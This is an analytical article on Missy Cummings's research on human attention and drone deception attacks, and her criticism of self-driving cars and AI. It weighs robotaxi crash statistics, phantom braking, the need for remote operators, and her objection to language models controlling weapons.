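Cummings's current ONR project extends the problem from single checks to attacks that unfold over months. George Mason University's *Cummings receives funding for project focused on synthesizing temporal logic* (2023) describes an adversary whose individual actions are subtle and largely harmless but add up to a successful attack. An operator might dismiss each small navigation error as a glitch and never connect them. The same source also confirms the grant's $1.6 million value and its dates.

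The project combines two kinds of model. The first uses temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order and timing of events. For example, a rule might require someone to inspect a drone that reports three unexplained course corrections within a week. Software can check a record of events against the rule without fatigue, but it finds only patterns that someone has described.

The second kind of model estimates the probability that a person will notice an event. If an operator had a 10 percent chance of noticing each of ten small actions, independently of the others, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. Real attention is less regular than this, as the four-hour experiment showed, and an operator who notices one odd event may still not recognize the plan behind it. Combining the models could show which sequences of actions a person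 is most likely to miss, and therefore where a warning would be most useful.

Cummings and her collaborators intend the models to apply to many kinds of systems. They plan to use them to develop defenses, counter-deception strategies, and displays that help people spot abnormalities in their work and intervene sooner. They appear to have published no results from the project as of December 2026, with nearly two years of funding left.

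## Cummings's public criticism of self-driving cars and AI, 2013 to 2026

Soon after the 2013 boredom paper, Cummings made a similar argument about cars. In 2014 she and Jason Ryan, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote in the magazine *TR News* that drivers would become bored, distracted and slow to take over if their cars needed them only occasionally. In *Hands Off* (Cummings, 2016), she told the US Senate commerce committee that companies were rushing out cars that were "absolutely not ready for widespread deployment", and attached the *TR News* article.

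Cummings supported research on self-driving cars but objected to how companies tested them. The cars of the time had trouble with bad weather and with police officers' hand signals. An attacker could mislead them with false GPS signals or a $60 laser. She wanted NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, to lead a program of tests in extreme conditions, and she wanted manufacturers to publish their results. She pointed out that no airliner may land itself until the Federal Aviation Administration has approved the test evidence.

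Google had advertised two million miles without an accident. Cummings answered that New York's taxis cover that distance in a day and a half. She cited an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The estimate matches a death rate for human drivers of about 1.1 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 275 million miles would bring three deaths on average, and the chance of none would be e⁻³, or about 5 percent. That chance is higher over a shorter distance, so a record without deaths would be weaker evidence of safety.

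### Tesla and the regulator

At Duke, Cummings also studied Tesla's driver-assistance technology. She reported "variable and often unsafe behaviors" (quoted in Autoblog, 2023) and called for more testing before such cars ran without a human in direct control. When NHTSA named her senior safety adviser in October 2021, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, accused her of bias, and some Tesla supporters sent death threats. Pete Buttigieg, the transportation secretary, defended the appointment.

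Cummings had a financial interest in Veoneer, an automotive technology company on whose board she had sat since 2018. She resigned from the board and sold her shares before starting at NHTSA, which in January 2022 required her to recuse herself from matters involving Tesla. Her board seat was a good reason to check the Duke results but not evidence that they were wrong. In *Missy Cummings*, an early 2025 podcast interview from the Center for Auto Safety, she disclosed occasional paid work for the state of California and legal work in cases involving Uber, Lyft and Tesla drivers.

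### Drivers who stop paying attention

The 2014 article relied on driving-simulator studies by other research groups, which found that drivers of highly automated cars paid less attention, used their phones more and reacted more slowly in emergencies. In an interview, Physics Today's *Q&A* (September 2026), Cummings described a study of her own. People drove in a simulator for four hours while researchers measured their brain activity, which fell on average after about 20 minutes. She did not give the number of participants or the funder. The participants did the driving themselves, so the result shows that long drives dull attention even without automation, but not how much worse automation makes the problem.

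Other evidence supports her on that point. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, wrote that the monotony of supervising a partly automated car tires people's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* reports that Kyle Shanahan, a football coach who had used Tesla's system for years, wrongly believed it was on when he bent down to pick up his phone. His car veered into oncoming traffic. The article also quotes a 72-year-old who sees poorly at night and credits her Tesla with keeping her from hitting a pedestrian. A driver-assistance system may therefore prevent some crashes and cause others.

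This is the best supported of Cummings's claims, but it concerns cars that need a supervising driver. It doesn't apply to robotaxis, which have no driver whose attention could lapse.

### Software in unfamiliar situations

After leaving NHTSA, Cummings extended her criticism to AI in general. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, July 2023), she argued that self-driving cars and chatbots both make statistical guesses from past examples, so both can fail when the world doesn't match those examples.

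She cited a series of crashes as evidence. In March 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit the back of an articulated bus. The robotaxi's software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected laser measurements that showed the correct position. In June 2022 another Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because it predicted that an oncoming car would also turn, which was impossible at that car's speed. The two cars collided, and passengers in both were hurt.

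Crashes like these show how the software can fail, but not whether it fails more often than people do. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* also replies that one validated update can correct a mistake in thousands of vehicles at once. Cummings's article anticipates part of this argument. A fleet that moves to a city with different buses may need retraining, so the corrections never end, and each update could introduce new errors.

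More recently, Cummings's team tested several recent car models on a track, letting them steer themselves toward an inflatable dummy at 40 miles per hour, and repeated the test a couple of hundred times. She told Physics Today that one driver-assistance system on the market could not reliably detect the dummy. This is stronger evidence than a list of crashes because the conditions were controlled, but it applies to a system sold to drivers, and robotaxis use different systems. Cummings also distinguishes convenience features such as automatic lane changes, which worry her, from automatic braking and blind-spot warnings, which she calls must-haves.

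In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) argues that excessive caution is delaying cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. This criticism applies only partly to Cummings, who in 2023 called it irresponsible to demand a ban on AI, or even a pause, and asked for more government oversight instead.

### Whether robotaxis crash less than people

Supporters of self-driving cars often cited an NHTSA statistic to argue that human drivers cause 94 percent of crashes. Cummings objected that NHTSA had described the driver's error as only the last event in a chain and had warned against treating it as the cause. She added that removing the driver would still leave the errors of the people who write the software.

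In late 2024, Cummings and Bauchwitz published *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*, a study of more than 200 California crashes involving Waymo, Cruise and Zoox between December 2021 and November 2023. Waymo had about 10 crashes per million miles, according to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025). The average human driver had 2.2 and rideshare drivers had about 14. Cummings concluded that Waymo was at best on par with rideshare drivers, though the differences were not statistically significant.

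IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) got a very different answer in *Rise of the machines*. They compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human-driven miles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and found that Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower.

Most of the disagreement comes from what counts as a crash. Until 2025, federal rules made robotaxi companies report any physical contact, while people often don't tell the police even about crashes that hurt someone. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' reports one by one and dropped about a quarter, including incidents on private property and those with a person driving. For the rest, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and for Waymo the answer was yes or maybe in 18 percent of cases. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, an earlier analysis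 of California test cars, had compared unfiltered reports with a national rate, and the robotaxis looked far worse.

| Comparison | Robotaxi crashes counted | Robotaxis, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), 2015 to 2019 | All reported, with test drivers aboard | Waymo 15, Cruise 67 | 4.4 |
| Cummings and Bauchwitz, as given by Land Line | Reported to regulators | Waymo 10, Cruise up to 30, Zoox up to 40 | 2.2 average, 14 rideshare |
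| Teoh and colleagues, all crashes | Serious enough to report to police | Waymo 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Teoh and colleagues, injury crashes | The same, with an injury | Waymo 0.28 | 1.49 |

Applying the filter to Cummings and Bauchwitz's Waymo crashes would lower their rate from 10 to roughly 1.4, close to the IIHS figure, if three-quarters of the crashes were genuine and 18 percent of those were worth reporting. The two studies cover different years and places, so the match may be partly luck.

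Comparisons between robotaxis and humans also depend on which human drivers are used. Ride-hail drivers work the dense streets where robotaxis operate. The University of Michigan's transportation research institute (UMTRI, 2023) produced a ride-hail benchmark for San Francisco and explained that national police data are a poor guide to crash rates on such streets. General Motors and Cruise supported that work, and Cruise then compared its own cars with the benchmark. Cummings suspects that ride-hail drivers crash so often because they must keep checking their phones for the next fare. If so, matching their crash rate is a low standard for a robotaxi.

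Results also vary by city. Waymo's rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly above the human rate, though Waymo had driven very few miles there. For injury crashes, Waymo's San Francisco rate was about 76 percent below the human rate. Some of Waymo's advantage on injuries arises because nearly half of its cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt.

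Cummings argued in the 2025 podcast that Waymo would need at least 250 million miles for a definitive comparison with human drivers. That is roughly right for deaths. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so Waymo's having none over that distance is very little evidence either way. Injury crashes are much more common, and human drivers would have had about 75 over the same distance, compared with Waymo's 14.

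Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reported that Waymo's own research now covers more than 220 million driverless miles. It shows 94 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, and 93 percent fewer that injure pedestrians. An earlier peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, describes how Waymo matched human drivers to its cars by vehicle type, road type and location. On its safety page, Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, a 95 percent reduction, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even if chance had halved Waymo's count, the reduction would still be about 90 percent.

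Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) treated the question as open. That is fair for the industry as a whole, because most companies don't publish their mileage. It is hard to defend for Waymo's injury crashes in the cities where it has driven most, although IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Cummings's complaint that companies overstate their safety is better supported in the case of Cruise. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023, and California regulators fined the company after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the incident.

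### Braking for no reason

Cummings's most specific criticism is of phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for an object that isn't there and the driver behind runs into it. Tesla owners had sent NHTSA 758 complaints about phantom braking by May 2022. In nearly half of the crashes in the California data, another vehicle had hit the robotaxi from behind. In 2023 Cummings wrote that self-driving cars had rear-end collisions at roughly twice the rate of cars driven by people.

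The IIHS data suggest that "twice the rate" confuses a share of crashes with a rate per mile. In 20 percent of Waymo's reportable crashes, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo in a two-vehicle collision, compared with 11 percent for human drivers. But this happened to Waymo cars 40 percent less often per mile than to human-driven cars. Waymo's share is high because it has so few crashes of other kinds. The per-mile estimate is based on only 13 rear-end collisions, so the true difference could be anywhere from 65 percent fewer to 3 percent more.

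A rear-end collision doesn't prove that the car in front braked for no reason. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), a company report, describes 14 actual rear-end collisions. In eight of them, the Waymo car had stopped or was slowing gradually for a signal or traffic. Phantom braking remains a defect in some vehicles, and by March 2025 NHTSA was investigating Zoox for it. For Waymo, at least, the data no longer support the claim that robotaxis are hit from behind more often than other cars.

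### The people behind driverless cars

Cummings told Physics Today that "there is no such thing as truly self-driving cars" because remote staff watch over all of them. She cited a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco, when Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic while they waited for remote operators. In 2023 she had described a group of 20 Cruise cars that lost contact with their operations center and caused a massive traffic jam. Her own research on dispatch centers found that how tasks are divided matters, because remote operators can have too much or too little to do.

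Later events have supported the claim that remote staff are still necessary, but this doesn't show that the cars are unsafe. Waymo's remote staff assist the cars rather than steer them, and the company's crash figures already reflect any help they give. The weak point is a failure that affects many cars at once, as the outage did. Crash rates can miss the harm from such a failure, because a stopped car can delay an ambulance without hitting anything.

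### Generative AI and weapons

In the same interview, Cummings said of putting large language models in charge of weapons, "There has never been a worse idea." She also objected to using them in nuclear reactors. Her reason was that a model can answer the same question differently each time, which helps with creative work but makes its performance unpredictable.

She offered no experiment to support this. The argument also conflates inconsistency with error. The variation comes largely from a random choice among likely next words, which engineers can switch off. The model would then give the same answer each time, but that answer could still be wrong. Her stronger argument is that the model could err in a situation nobody has tested, which is also her objection to self-driving cars.

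### Where the criticism came from

Cummings's main public texts do not cite the ONR-funded studies. None of the 2014 article's 12 references is to her laboratory's work; they include two driving-simulator experiments, a review of research on trust in automation, Google blog posts and news reports about GPS jamming. The Senate testimony has two footnotes, one to that article and one to her earlier testimony on drones. The 2023 article names no study from the lab, although it mentions 20 years of designing and testing unmanned systems. In 2026 she spoke of a decade of research on modeling people's workload but did not name a paper or funder.

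The themes are nevertheless very close. The 2014 article warns of brittle automation, too much or too little trust, and boredom that leads to distraction, all of which had come up in the MIT experiments. It also uses the Northwest flight that overshot Minneapolis, an example that appears in the Navy-funded paper on alerts. The article says that "a significant body of research" links automation to boredom. Cummings was probably thinking partly of her own research, but she cited none of it there. Her account of remote operators who are idle for long stretches and then overloaded most closely matches the lab's findings.

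Cummings warned about GPS spoofing in 2014 and 2016. The lab's papers on whether drone operators could detect it appeared in 2018 and 2019, so the Duke experiments could not have influenced those warnings.

Cummings traces her concern with automation to the three years she flew F-18s, before the lab existed. She told Physics Today that one person a month died on average during that time, and she attributed all of the deaths to problems between people and machines. Pilots were often unsure whether they or the computer had control. Those accidents, and a rise in airline crashes in the same period, led her to return to school for a doctorate, which she finished in 2004, three years before the first ONR acknowledgment. She gave this account decades later, but it is consistent with the aviation crashes in her 2014 article.

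By 2016 she had also spent more than a dozen years researching driving and advising carmakers including Ford, Nissan, Toyota and Google, and she had a National Science Foundation project on pedestrians and self-driving cars. The testimony mentions the Navy only in connection with a $100 million robotic helicopter program she had managed, which used sensors similar to those on self-driving cars.

Cummings's criticism of computer vision stems from her later job at NHTSA, which was to read the crash reports that companies had to file. She told the Center for Auto Safety that these reports contained the first evidence of phantom braking in self-driving cars. That led her to study why computer vision fails. Her NHTSA experience also sparked her interest in a new teaching program on the design and deployment of AI, according to India Education Diary's *AI and robotics researcher joins George Mason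 University*.
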